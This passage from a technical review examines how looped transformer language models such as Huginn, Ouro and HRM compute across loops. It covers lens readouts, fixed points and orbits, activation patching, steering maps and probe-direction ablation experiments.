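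The number of hops per loop isn't comparable either. A loop is four layers in the small models but 24 or 48 in Ouro. After one loop, Ouro answers 58 or 65 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. Assuming it guesses blindly when it fails to combine the facts, it combines them in about 44 or 54 percent of scenes. Many questions therefore seem to need only one loop for both hops, and the failures that Mu and Wang study are the questions that one loop wasn't enough to answer.

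## Huginn and Ouro: arithmetic readouts, orbits and fixed points

Arithmetic problems, like the invented scenes in the Ouro experiments, have known intermediate results. If a model works out (2 × 3) + 1 by multiplying in one loop and adding in a later one, a readout should show 6 before 7. In 2025, Lu and colleagues looked for this order in Huginn.

### Two operations in 16 loops

The test used 2,000 questions from a set made for testing GPT-3. Each asks for two operations on three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. A system message told Huginn to return only the final answer, and four solved examples showed only final answers, so any intermediate result had to stay in the hidden state. With 16 loops, Huginn got 19 percent right.

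For the main test, Lu and colleagues kept 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. After every loop, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by the score a lens gave it at the last position. They tracked the ranks of the intermediate result, the final result and, as a baseline, the word "the".

The intermediate and final results both climbed the ranking quickly in the first few loops. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should have climbed first and the final result some loops later. In most examples the two swapped places around loop 6, and Lu and colleagues suggest that Huginn might be revising its answer based on the intermediate result. It is unclear which result led before the swap, because their description also puts the final result ahead throughout.

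The word "the" is a weak baseline for this test. All four solved examples had one-digit answers, which could have led Huginn to favour digits in general. In the similar questions for which Lu and colleagues list the top tokens, the top five after loop 8 were all digits under the coda lens. An intermediate result of 6 could therefore rise in rank just because it is a digit. A digit that appears nowhere in the calculation would have been a better baseline.

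### Two lenses, opposite readings

Before this test, Lu and colleagues had to decide which of the four looped layers to read. For 100 questions, they recorded how the token Huginn eventually produced ranked after each of the 68 layer evaluations. Its rank jumped up and down every four layers, or once per loop.

The rank jumps differed between the two lenses. With the logit lens, the final token ranked high after the first three looped layers and far down after the fourth. With the coda lens, it ranked high only after the fourth. At that layer, the coda lens gave digits, while the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" for the same state. After the first looped layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".

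Lu and colleagues suspect that the fourth layer differs because its output feeds both the next loop and the coda. For the 67 questions, they used the logit lens on the third looped layer and the coda lens on the fourth. The other combinations of layer and lens showed no sign of step-by-step work either.

### With and without written reasoning

They also tested Huginn on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, with eight solved examples that gave only the answers.

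| Written reasoning | Loops | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | 4 | 3.11% |
| No | 8 | 4.47% |
| No | 16 | 4.78% |
| No | 32 | 4.93% |
| No | 64 | 4.70% |
| No | 128 | 4.93% |
| No | 256 | 4.62% |
| Yes | 64 | 24.87% (strict matching), 38.13% (flexible matching) |

Going from four loops to 32 adds less than two percentage points, and further loops add nothing. Looping made a large difference in Geiping and colleagues' tests with written reasoning, so it seems to help Huginn mainly when the model can also write out its working.

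This limits how much Huginn can do before it writes a token, but it isn't evidence about the method. A model could take two steps in sequence inside its loops and still fail at word problems that need five.

### How much the negative result shows

Lu and colleagues trained no probes. That matters because, as in the ring puzzle, probes can often read intermediate results that the lens misses.

They also read only the last position. In (9 + 8) × 2, a model has all it needs to compute 17 at the closing bracket, and it could store the result there for later positions to use. Massoli and colleagues' models stored intermediate entities at earlier positions in this way, so a lens at the last position would have missed most of them.

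Huginn's low accuracy is another problem. Its overall accuracy was 19 percent, and guessing a random digit would give the right answer to one single-digit question in ten. Some of the 67 correct answers are therefore probably lucky guesses with no intermediate result to find.

Huginn's training may also explain the early answers. Geiping and colleagues drew a new loop count for each training step, so the same coda and output head had to predict well after few loops as well as after many. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found some evidence of this effect. Throughout Huginn's loops, the logit lens's top token matched the token Huginn eventually wrote at 15 to 25 percent of positions. In the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an untied model, the figure never exceeded 9 percent.

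Because training backpropagates through only the last eight loops, it can't reinforce a loop for producing a result that becomes useful more than eight loops later. A procedure spread over 30 loops would therefore be hard to learn. But two operations fit easily into eight loops, so this limit is a poor explanation for not finding a two-step procedure.

The study is evidence against the idea that Huginn puts the intermediate result into output format at the last position and only later replaces it with the answer. Lu and colleagues say that hidden reasoning could be too subtle or spread out for their tools to detect, and they recommend activation patching as a next step.

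### Huginn keeps recomputing its answer

Wang and Reid used a lens that corrects for the difference in format between an early state and a later one. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change in the current state affects a chosen later state, averaged over many texts:

J = average of ∂h(later) / ∂h(now)

The lens then applies the output head to J·h instead of h. The matrices were fitted on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In Huginn, a lens worked only when the later state was at most about two loops away, so the eventual set had one for the end of every loop. An earlier set, aimed only at loops 4, 8, 12 and 16, had made the content of the state seem to build up over the loops. With a lens for every loop, the content stayed roughly level through the middle loops.

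Given the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Huginn's state contained Tokyo by loop 2 or 3, and it stayed readable through all 16 loops. When the question was the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the answer appeared late and faintly. Harder questions thus take more loops, which fits a step-by-step procedure but also many others. The reported readings are for Tokyo, so they don't show whether Japan appeared first.

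Tokyo could persist because the state stores it or because every loop computes it again. Huginn receives the encoded prompt at every loop, so Wang and Reid tested this by switching to the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word from a chosen loop onward. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the switch came at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one came close to the top of the ranking within about four.

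Huginn therefore keeps very little of what earlier loops computed unless the prompt supports it. On simple questions like these, it can get from the wrong answer to the right one in a few loops, so its procedure must be short. The result doesn't extend to problems that need more loops, and Wang and Reid's prompts were all easy.

Most of the later loops evidently change little on ordinary text too. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) found that halving the number of loops in Huginn raised its prediction loss by only 0.0018 nats. Of the five model configurations tested, Huginn was the only one whose loops shrank small disturbances to the state. Skipping or comparing Huginn's late loops is therefore uninformative, as it is for any model close to a fixed point.

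### Ouro rebuilds its answer in each loop

Ouro gets its prompt only once, and its output head has to make a prediction after every loop. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model, Wang and Reid found that the output after loop 3 already matched the final output for 92 percent of tokens. A few prompts show what happens before then:

- When asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, Ouro ranks Paris first from the end of loop 1.
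- For the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the middle layers of loop 1 contain only words such as "footwear" and "shoe". Italy appears in loop 2.
- For 47 + 38, "eighty" appears at the end of loop 2, but the middle layers settle on the answer only in loop 4.

The sum looks as if it is calculated in stages, with the tens before the units. A rough estimate would also give "eighty", though, so one sum isn't enough to tell which is happening.

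A related question shows an intermediate result, Italy, more clearly. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira when asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Wang and Reid counted the combinations of layer and position at which each concept was present. The count for Italy rose from 177 in the first loop to 390 in the last. The count for "euro", a tempting wrong answer, peaked in loop 2 and then fell from 259 to 188. Huginn answered "the Euro", and Italy and related words hardly appeared in its state.

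However, Italy doesn't simply stay in Ouro's state from one loop to the next. The Jacobian lens could follow it from the middle of a loop to the end, but not into the middle of the next loop. Wang and Reid's explanation is that training makes each loop convert its state into output format for the prediction, so the next loop has to convert it back before continuing.

*Loop as a Bridge* (2026) reports a result that fits this account: Ouro could identify a concept inserted into its state mainly when the insertion was made in the last loop. If each loop rebuilds its contents, it would tend to lose earlier insertions. A concept readable in loops 2, 3 and 4 may also be there because Ouro derived it three times, so the number of loops for which a value remains readable can't be taken as a measure of memory.

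### Drawing a path through 5,280 dimensions

One can also study how the state moves without decoding it. Huginn's state at each position consists of 5,280 numbers, so plotting its path requires choosing a few directions to look along. Principal component analysis picks the directions in which the states vary most. It first collects the states s of all tokens after all loops, N vectors in total, and subtracts their mean m. It then computes the covariance matrix

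C = (1/N) Σ (s − m)(s − m)ᵀ

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. The coordinate of a state s along component v is v·(s − m). Geiping and colleagues computed the components separately for each text and plotted the first six in pairs, giving three two-dimensional plots of each token's path.

They describe three kinds of path:

- *Settling.* Many tokens move to a fixed point and stay there.
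- *Orbits.* Some tokens keep circling. The clearest example is the "3" in a GSM8K problem about Claire, who makes a 3 egg omelette. Its state circles in all three pictures. Words that shape the response, such as "makes" and "thinks", often orbit too.
- *Steady drift.* The state of the token "wrong" in one prompt keeps moving in a single direction. Geiping and colleagues call such tokens sliders.

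They also measured each state's distance from the state after 128 loops, which approximates the end point. Key parts of the question and the beginning of the response took longest to settle. Three identical dots in the same text settled differently, so the path depends on context as well as the token.

Geiping and colleagues offer two guesses, neither of which they tested, about what these movements are for. Orbits might resemble the periodic patterns that other researchers have found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic. A drift could count loops, which would be useful because Huginn's input doesn't include the loop number.

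A state that spirals slowly into a fixed point looks like an orbit if the plot stops too soon. The plot can also miss a small movement that matters at one position, because its components reflect variation across the whole text.

Huginn's paths carry information about whether its answers are right. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained a classifier to predict this from the states after up to 32 loops. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, the classifier scored close to 1.0 on simple arithmetic word problems and about 0.8 on Python programming problems. In their plots of individual problems, paths to correct answers lay closer together than paths to wrong ones.

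This is limited evidence about algorithms, because a classifier could do well just by recognizing which problems are hard, and correctness isn't a value that any step of a calculation produces. The experiment also complicates Geiping and colleagues' finding that Huginn follows similar paths from different random starting states, because Du and colleagues got both right and wrong answers to some problems by changing only the starting noise.

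### A separate fixed point for each layer

In April 2026, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, showed that a state can settle and still move in a circle, depending on when one reads it. Suppose that a block has two layers, B₁ and then B₂, and that the state x at the end of a loop has reached a fixed point:

B₂(B₁(x)) = x

Call the state between the layers y = B₁(x). One loop later, that state is

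B₁(B₂(y)) = B₁(B₂(B₁(x))) = B₁(x) = y

So y is also fixed, but x and y can be far apart. The state looks constant when read once per loop, even though it alternates between x and y when read after every layer. With four looped layers, as in Huginn, the cycle has four points.

Lu and colleagues' rankings jump regularly because each of Huginn's layers settles into its own state, and different lenses work better on different states. The readings therefore repeat every four layers, which is one loop, even after the calculation has finished. This cycle isn't an orbit in Geiping and colleagues' sense, because an orbit would still be visible in readings taken once per loop.

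Blayney and colleagues measured how far each layer's state was from its value after 128 loops, using 256 GSM8K problems. Huginn settled quickly, as did a Llama model converted to loops and a looped model called Parcae. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro kept drifting, even though the steps between its successive loops became small. Ouro was trained with only four loops, so its training didn't require it to be stable after 128. Its design may also be partly responsible. In untrained 12-layer models, no design was stable without input injection, and Ouro's normalization arrangement was unstable even with it.

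Attention settles as the states do. Blayney and colleagues prove that if a layer's input barely changes from one loop to the next, its attention pattern barely changes either. In all four models, each layer's attention over the first eight loops was most similar to its own attention in other loops. This is some evidence against a pointer-like walk, in which attention has to move to a new link at every hop. But the comparison averages over attention heads and examples, so it could miss a few heads whose attention does move.

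They also compared one loop with a full pass through an ordinary model by measuring how widely each layer spreads its attention. The converted Llama's profile had a correlation of 0.89 with the original's. The correlation with Llama was 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. A loop in the converted Llama, and to some extent in Ouro, therefore resembles another pass over the whole problem more than it resembles one small step. Huginn's loops don't follow this pattern.

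In Huginn, linear probes that picked the answers to multiple-choice science questions improved for about the first ten loops before levelling off, which suggests that the model's computation continues for more loops than the sushi question required.

### How often orbits occur

Blayney and colleagues then counted the tokens in the GSM8K test questions that don't settle. For each token, they computed the cosine similarity between its state after every loop and its state after loop 128. They treated a token as settled if at least 90 percent of its states had a similarity of 0.95 or more. For the other tokens, they removed any steady trend and looked for a regular oscillation with at least two full cycles.

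The result depended on the text before the question. For their orbit plots, Geiping and colleagues had put a long description of Huginn as a careful, curious assistant there.

| Text before the question | Tokens that don't settle | Tokens that orbit | Questions with at least one unsettled token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
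| Long description of the assistant | 0.14% | 0.13% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.83% |

Orbits are rare in every row, though the long description makes them much more common, and its length alone doesn't account for the increase. The mathematical questions are the same throughout, so Huginn can evidently process most of them without an orbit.

The count misses small orbits because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 differ by about 32 percent of that length. A state could therefore keep moving by nearly a third of its size and still count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them. With other settings, they still found that orbits were rare and that the long description made them more common.

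Even in the question with the largest orbit, attention was spread in much the same way in each loop. So the orbit didn't visibly change the general kind of work each layer did, although this coarse measure doesn't capture the values each layer was working on.

### Small turns within a block, large moves between blocks

Spirals also appear in a smaller model with a different layout. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 in which layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7 loop separately. They measured the length of each step, Δ(k) = x(k+1) − x(k), and the angle between one step and the next.

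Steps became much shorter within five to ten loops. The cosine between successive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65 late in training, an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees. At these angles each step still goes partly in the direction of the last, although Pappone and colleagues describe the steps as increasingly orthogonal. The move from one looped part to the next was much larger than the average step inside a part. Pappone and colleagues conclude that looping makes small refinements, while passing through different layers makes the larger changes.

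This describes how the state moves and doesn't identify what the refinements compute. A state spiraling into a fixed point also follows a path that turns while its steps shrink. The study covers a single model and averages its measurements over tokens. Huginn has only one looped block, so the larger of the two scales has no direct counterpart there.

The turning affects stopping rules based on step length. A state that circles at constant speed never produces a short step, and a loose threshold can stop a model while its direction is still changing. Pappone and colleagues instead stop when the difference between successive steps, ‖Δ(k) − Δ(k−1)‖, is small twice in a row. Their rule kept prediction quality almost constant over a wide range of thresholds, while the step-length rule got worse as its threshold rose.

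### Does oscillation compute anything?

An oscillation could be part of the calculation or left over after it has finished. Park and Rusch tested both possibilities in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (October 2026). They used HRM, the Sudoku model that Ren and Liu had examined, and FPRM, a puzzle solver that stops when it reaches a fixed point.

Close to a fixed point, a block acts almost like multiplication by a fixed matrix. Park and Rusch split the remaining distance to the solution into a slowly shrinking oscillation u and everything else, e:

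u(t+1) = S u(t)

e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t)

The term B u(t) disturbs the rest of the state for as long as the oscillation lasts. Even if e would settle quickly by itself, it settles only as fast as the oscillation does. The slowdown can be large. A distance that shrinks by 10 percent per loop takes 66 loops to become a thousand times smaller, while one that shrinks by 2 percent takes 342.

To check this, they waited until a model was close to a solution, removed the oscillation once, and let the model continue unchanged. It settled earlier, by about the amount the equations predicted. The median settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. FPRM's decoded answer stayed the same, so this late oscillation only delayed settling.

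The back-and forth part of each update may do more earlier in the run. When Park and Rusch halved it in every FPRM update, starting before the answer had stabilized, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. Removing a similar amount of movement in a direction that didn't oscillate lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Halving the back-and-forth part only after the answer had stabilized didn't lower accuracy.

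The early effect is uncertain because its 95 percent confidence interval, a loss of 0.6 to 13.1 points, includes the 1.1 points lost in the control. Park and Rusch ran none of these tests on Huginn, whose orbits seem to last much longer than a fading oscillation.

### What would make an orbit meaningful

An orbit can hold an algorithm's state only if the position on the circle stands for something in the task, which is possible in principle. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes small recurrent networks whose hidden states circle when the networks receive random input. The states slow down in certain regions of the orbit, and each region corresponds to a different output. The four-state cycle in the parity model is a similar case in a looped transformer, but only for alternating inputs.

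To test whether a token's orbit in Huginn encodes a task variable, such as the last digit of a running sum, a researcher could start by finding the plane in which the token's state circles. If the state has coordinates (a, b) in that plane, measured from the centre of the orbit, its phase θ is the angle of the point (a, b). The phase would then have to predict the variable on prompts that weren't used to find the plane. If Huginn stored digits like hours on a ten-hour clock, neighbouring digits would be 36 degrees apart.

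The comparison has to be between different prompts after the same loop, because the phase on any regular orbit advances with the loop number and would seem to track any quantity that grows by one per loop. The random starting state allows another check. If the same prompt ends at different phases from different starts but still gives the same answer, the phase can't determine that answer.

Prediction isn't enough, because a pattern can be readable without affecting the output. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) studied language models that compute a series of hidden vectors, called latent thoughts, before answering. In models from the Llama-3.2 family, removing these vectors lowered accuracy on arithmetic but didn't change it on questions about paths through a graph, so a search pattern found in the vectors for the graph questions couldn't explain the answers.

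The researcher therefore also has to shift the phase and see whether the answer changes as predicted. One way is to rotate the state within the plane and leave everything else alone:

s′ = s + V(R(φ) − I)Vᵀ(s − c)

The two columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane, c is the centre of the orbit, R(φ) is a rotation by the angle φ, and I is the identity matrix. In the clock example, rotating the state by 36 degrees should change the digit by one, and rotating it by 72 degrees should change the digit by two. Moving the state equally far in a random plane should not have this effect.

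Huginn receives the prompt again at every loop, which can erase a change to its state within a few loops. A phase shift at loop 5 might therefore not affect the answer at loop 32 even if the phase held a digit, so the researcher would have to shift the phase shortly before the state is used or repeat the shift at every loop. Geiping and colleagues did not run either part of the test on the orbits they found, and Blayney and colleagues left explaining the orbits to future work.

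## Testing whether the model uses what was read

The proposed test of Huginn's orbits is to change the state and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Researchers have already run similar tests on other looped models.

### Why a readable value may be idle

A value that a probe finds can be left over from an earlier step, like the nodes on the ring that probes still find after the walk has passed them, or it can be a trace of the prompt. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) added an irrelevant sentence containing a colour word to arithmetic problems, then compared versions of each prompt that differed only in that word. At the last token of the prompt, where Ouro-1.4B is about to answer, a probe given these comparisons identified the colour 99 to 100 percent of the time. Every token that Merin varied left a trace there, so a probe that seems to find a sum may be reading the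 numbers that go into it. This error is less likely in the ring puzzle, because every prompt names all 16 nodes and only the links determine which one comes third.

A model can use a value at one token position but not at another. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, for the capital of the country containing a given city. The model never writes the country's name. At the last token of the prompt, a probe read the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole state there with one from another question left the answer unchanged. At the last token of the city's name, replacing only the directions that encode the country changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than replacing random directions did.

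Tests of whether the model uses what was read range from replacing the whole state at a position to removing a single direction from it. A large change is hard for the model to work around, but it doesn't show which part of the state mattered. Researchers change states rather than weights because a looped model uses the same weights in every loop, so changing them affects every loop. Zhang and colleagues altered feed-forward weights that seemed important for certain loops. The damage grew with every loop and was no greater in the chosen loops than in the others.

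### Replacing the whole state

Sesodia and colleagues tested their ring models by running two prompts with the same ring but different start nodes. They copied the state of one run (the donor) into the other (the receiver) after the same number of loops, then let the receiver finish.

In their example, the receiver starts at node 3 and should make four hops, through 11, 6 and 2, to reach the answer, 9. The donor starts at node 0. When given the donor's state from the end of loop 2, the receiver answers 7, the node four hops from 0.

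The patch covers both the query position and the first digit of the answer, because some nodes are written with two digits. Patching only the query position changed the first digit, but the second digit of a two-digit answer matched the donor's in fewer than a tenth of cases. The model evidently doesn't pass the finished answer from one digit to the next.

The table gives the results for the five runs of the four-layer block with eight loops, on six-hop queries. Its last column is for a harder test, in which the two prompts have different rings.

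| Run | Same ring: donor's answer | Different rings: combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% only from loop 6 on | at most 19%, after loop 5 |
| Second | 100% from loop 2 on | at most 6% |
| Third | 100% from loop 2 on | at most 6% |
| Fourth | 97% after loop 2, at least 99.8% later | at most 6% |
| Fifth | 46 to 70% | at most 6% |

Sesodia and colleagues plot the first three runs. In two of them, the model always gives the donor's answer once the patch comes after loop 2. The fifth run is a poor test because it answers only 76 percent of these queries correctly without a patch. An untrained model gives neither the donor's answer nor the receiver's.

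In the second and third runs, even the answer to a four-hop query became readable only in loop 5. A patch after loop 2 therefore can't copy over a finished answer to a six-hop query, and the remaining loops must do further computation that depends on the patched state. The first run is weaker evidence because the model reaches the end of a four-hop walk in loop 4. The answer to a six-hop query may well be complete by loop 6, and copying it then would show only that the output head reads the state. Before loop 6, the model in this run may still be using the start node in the receiver's question, which the patch leaves in place.

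Even the clearest runs don't show that the model continues from the node that the probe found. Liang and colleagues point out that replacing a whole state can carry over several things. The donor's state may also contain its start node, the number of hops left and links collected from the prompt. After an early patch, the model could therefore restart the donor's walk from the beginning. Restarting is less plausible after loop 5, when only three loops remain for six hops. A patch at that point still gives the donor's answer every time in the second and third runs.

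### A donor from another ring

The harder test is whether the model can take the current node from one ring and continue on another. Suppose the receiver has the five-node ring D→B→E→C→A→D, the donor has D→C→B→A→E→D, and both must make three hops from D. Without a transfer, the receiver should answer C and the donor should answer A. If the model makes one hop per loop, the donor has reached B after two loops and has one hop left. If the receiver gets this state and follows its own link from B, it should answer E.

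On the 16-node ring, guessing would give this combined answer about 6 percent of the time. Only the first run did better, reaching 19 percent at best. None of the models with 16 loops beat guessing either.

This could mean that the models don't use the current node at all, but there are other explanations. The expected answer assumes that the donor makes one hop in each loop before the patch, but these models often take two loops to make the first hop. If the donor in the example were one hop late, it would be at C with two hops left, and the receiver would correctly continue through A to D. The test would count this as a failure because it expects E.

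The state could also identify the current node by something specific to the donor's prompt, such as the position of its link in the shuffled list. The probe would still read the right node, but the next loop would look up the wrong link in the receiver's prompt. Alternatively, the model may have already gathered several later links of the donor's ring. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patched value may not fit its new context and that a patch can create states unlike any the model normally has.

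A partial patch like the one Massoli and colleagues used on chains of stored facts could narrow this down. When they patched in the first four loops, the donor's answer appeared before the fifth loop in at most 0.4 percent of cases, so the patch can't simply have delivered a finished answer. It also couldn't carry over conflicting links from the donor, because that model's facts are in its weights. A fairer version of the harder test would copy only the probe's directions between two rings and allow for the donor's actual pace.

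### Corrupting one position at one loop

Running products allow a more precise prediction because each position has its own value and completion time. For example, in a model that solves one position per loop, we could replace the product at position 2 of the earlier cup operations *a, b, a, b* with ABC.

| Corruption of position 2 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
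| none | BAC | BCA | CBA | CAB |
| after loop 2 | BAC | ABC | BAC | BCA |
| after loop 4 | BAC | ABC | CBA | CAB |

Positions 3 and 4 are still pending after loop 2, so they compute their answers from the wrong product. After loop 4, they are finished and their answers don't change. The table assumes that position 2 keeps whatever value it receives.

In each of two models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one loop with a random substitute, testing 72 combinations of position and loop. The replacement disrupted later positions that were still pending, but not those the frontier had already passed. The boundary between disrupted and unaffected positions moved at the same speed as in the decoded answers. In a parallel scan, the number of unaffected positions would double with each loop.

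Damage never spread to an earlier position, but this was probably unavoidable. The models had no position markers, so they could learn the order of the operations only if each position attended just to itself and earlier ones. The evidence comes from the moving boundary, whose speed the model's design doesn't fix. It shows that the frontier found with the logit lens reflects when later positions need a product, not just when a product reaches output format.

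The researchers also corrupted the output of one part of the two-layer block at a time. Damage to other positions came almost entirely from corrupting the first layer's attention, which had more than ten times the effect of corrupting the second layer's attention. Corrupting either feed-forward network had an effect between these two. The frontier therefore moves forward mainly through the first layer's attention, which every loop reuses.

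### Models that repair the damage

The damage at the corrupted position itself varies greatly between models. The table shows this damage when Zhang and colleagues corrupted a product that the model had already finished. A value of 1 would mean that the answer is always lost.

| Model | Damage at the corrupted position |
|---|---|
| A5, one loop per position | .02 |
| S4, tight budget | .95 |
| S4, one loop for every two positions | .96 |
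| S5, taught pairs first | .99 |

The last three models apparently never correct a finished product. A random substitute would be right by chance once in 24 times for S4 and once in 120 times for S5, so permanent damage should give error rates of about .96 and .99. Of the models tested, only the A5 model restores the right value within a loop. Speed does not predict this ability, since the S5 model's frontier also moves one position per loop.

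What happens to a transplanted state depends on whether the model repairs it. Zhang and colleagues copied the solved positions from a run on one input into a run on a second input after loop 16. The S4 model kept 97 to 100 percent of the transplanted products, while the A5 model returned to the second input's products at 99 percent of the positions.

As with Huginn, a patch with no lasting effect is therefore ambiguous. Transplanting states in the A5 model and looking only at the final answers would make its stored products seem irrelevant. Checking the state again one loop after the patch would show that the model had repaired it.

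### Changing the state that enters a frozen block

Wu and colleagues tested something different with their ten-node graph models: whether the same block can make one hop or two, depending on the state it receives. They froze the weights and inserted a learned linear map J before an extra loop:

h(t+1) = F(J(h(t)))

J changes the state at each token separately, so it can't move information from one position to another. Any link the model still has to look up must come through the frozen block. The map has 25,088 adjustable numbers.

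A model trained with six loops first answered an eight-hop query, then ran one extra loop. This loop moved to the next node in 48.2 percent of cases without a map, and in 99.6 percent with a map trained to produce the next node. Another map, trained to move two nodes ahead, succeeded in 98.2 percent of cases. Neither the model nor the maps had been trained on the test graphs.

So the same weights can carry out different moves, and the state is enough to determine which one. This doesn't show that the unsteered model selects its moves in the same way, because J was added and trained for this purpose. A map also can't select any arbitrary move, because the available moves depend on how the block was trained.

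### Attention patterns without the content

To find how the map works, Wu and colleagues separated where attention looks from what it finds there. The output of an attention head is

z = αV

where α is the pattern, the weight given to each position, and V holds the content available at those positions. Suppose that the donor's walk is at node 3 and its ring contains 3→7. The receiver's walk is at node 5, and its ring contains 5→1 and 3→8. Copying only α makes the receiver look up node 3 in its own ring, so it should answer 8. Copying the head's whole output brings over what the donor found, so the answer should be 7.

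The researchers ran the same test on Ouro-2.6B, giving it ten shuffled sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and asking who has the letter after eight transfers. They fine-tuned the model on questions with one to four transfers, froze it, and then trained a map on questions with one to eight. The model answered 251 of 256 eight-transfer questions correctly with the map and none without it.

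| Patch | Outcome measured | Graph models | Ouro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's pattern only | receiver's link from the donor's node | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Donor's head output | donor's answer | 80.9% | 93.8% |
| Steered pattern into unsteered run | steered answer | 39.2% → 61.6% | 0% → 96.9% |
| Unsteered pattern into steered run | steered answer | 99.7% → 68.1% | 98.0% → 0% |

The first two rows come close to showing the lookup in the pointer example directly. At Ouro's fourth loop, the patched heads find the sentence about the person who holds the letter and read the next person's name. The patch covers just 16 heads in three layers.

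In Ouro, the pattern accounts for nearly all of the map's effect in the last loop. Patching only the content scored zero, as did patching in patterns from an unrelated ring, from loop 2 or from other heads. In the graph models, the pattern transfers only part of the effect, so the map must change other things the block needs.

Patterns can also change how many hops the model takes. When Wu and colleagues put the pattern from a two-hop run into a one-hop run of the graph models, the share of two-hop answers rose from 0.1 to 65.9 percent. Putting the pattern from a one-hop run into a two-hop run raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5 to 78.5 percent.

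They also replaced the attention queries, which broke many correct answers, and then restored the original output of the selected heads. This repaired 74.0 percent of the broken answers in the graph models and all 249 in Ouro. Restoring comparison heads instead repaired 0.5 percent in the graph models and none in Ouro.

The graph results average only three models, which Wu and colleagues chose because their readouts showed both one-hop and two-hop moves, and the Ouro results come from only one fine-tuned model. The comparisons of pattern and content come from steered runs. They show that the frozen block can perform this lookup, but Ouro couldn't answer eight-transfer questions without steering.

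### Control fades with repeated use

If J put the state into exactly the form the block needs for the next step, we could alternate J and the block to walk any number of steps. Wu and colleagues tried this on five models trained with six loops. The first column gives the number of nodes each model moves per loop without steering, from loop 2 onward. The other columns give accuracy after two steered loops.

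| Unsteered moves | One-hop map twice | Two-hop map twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 93.6% | 68.0% |
| 2, 8, 0, 7, 1 | 83.2% | 28.8% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 22.8% | 97.8% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 17.7% | 84.6% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 19.8% | 91.7% |

The three models that naturally move two nodes at a time can repeat a two-hop move but not a one-hop move. This is some evidence that the maps rely on moves the block already makes. If J supplied the whole method, the number of nodes a model naturally moves at a time should matter less.

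Steering became less accurate over repeated loops in all five models. In the first-row model, accuracy with the one-hop map fell to 56.3 percent at the third steered loop. By the eighth, mixed sequences of the one-hop and two-hop maps scored between 9 and 12 percent in every model, about as well as guessing among ten nodes. The order of the maps also mattered. In the first-row model, one hop followed by two reached the right node 65 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for two hops followed by one.

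The likely cause is that each map was trained only on states from the end of loop 6. A steered loop leaves a slightly different state, and the differences add up. Training for repeated use postpones the problem. A map for chains of stored relations, trained on lengths 4 to 16, was right 99.9 percent of the time in that range and 85.7 percent at length 19. Over lengths 25 to 32, its accuracy was only 1.7 percent, about what guessing among the 64 entities would give.

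### Removing the probe's direction

The most specific test deletes only what the probe reads. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the state z becomes

z − (z·w)w

Deleting the direction w prevents the original probe from detecting anything along it. If the model's answer depends on what the probe detected, deleting w should degrade the answer more than deleting a random direction does.

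*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) applied this test to HRM, the looped Sudoku solver. Each of HRM's 16 main loops passes two states, called high-level and low-level, to the next. After the last loop, linear probes were about 88 percent accurate at detecting whether a cell's digit was repeated in its row, column or box. Removing the probes' directions hardly changed the solutions, about as little as removing random directions did.

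The states themselves affect the output. Setting the high-level state to zero in the last loop lowered the share of correct cells by 26 percentage points, from 81.8 percent. Replacing it with the high-level state from another puzzle lowered the share by 61 points at an early loop and 67 at the last. The output then followed the other puzzle, even overwriting some of the digits given at the start.

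HRM's maze results show why probing alone can't identify which state the model relies on. Probes detected a valid path with similar accuracy in both states (96 percent in the high-level state and 92 percent in the low-level one). Yet from the fifth loop on, replacing the low-level state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect before the last loop. Setting the low-level state to zero in a single loop reduced that share by at most 4.5 points. The model can apparently rebuild a missing route but is misled by a wrong one, so zeroing a state can make it seem unimportant even when replacing it has a large effect.

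Rodrigues and Kang also looked for important features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a state as a combination of a few active features out of about 2,000. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random features.

### What the HRM result refutes

The experiment shows that a probe can succeed on a direction that HRM does not depend on. It also weakens Rodrigues and Kang's description of HRM as "constraint-aware". Their patches show that the high-level state carries a solution that improves over the loops, but the evidence that HRM tracks broken constraints comes from the probes.

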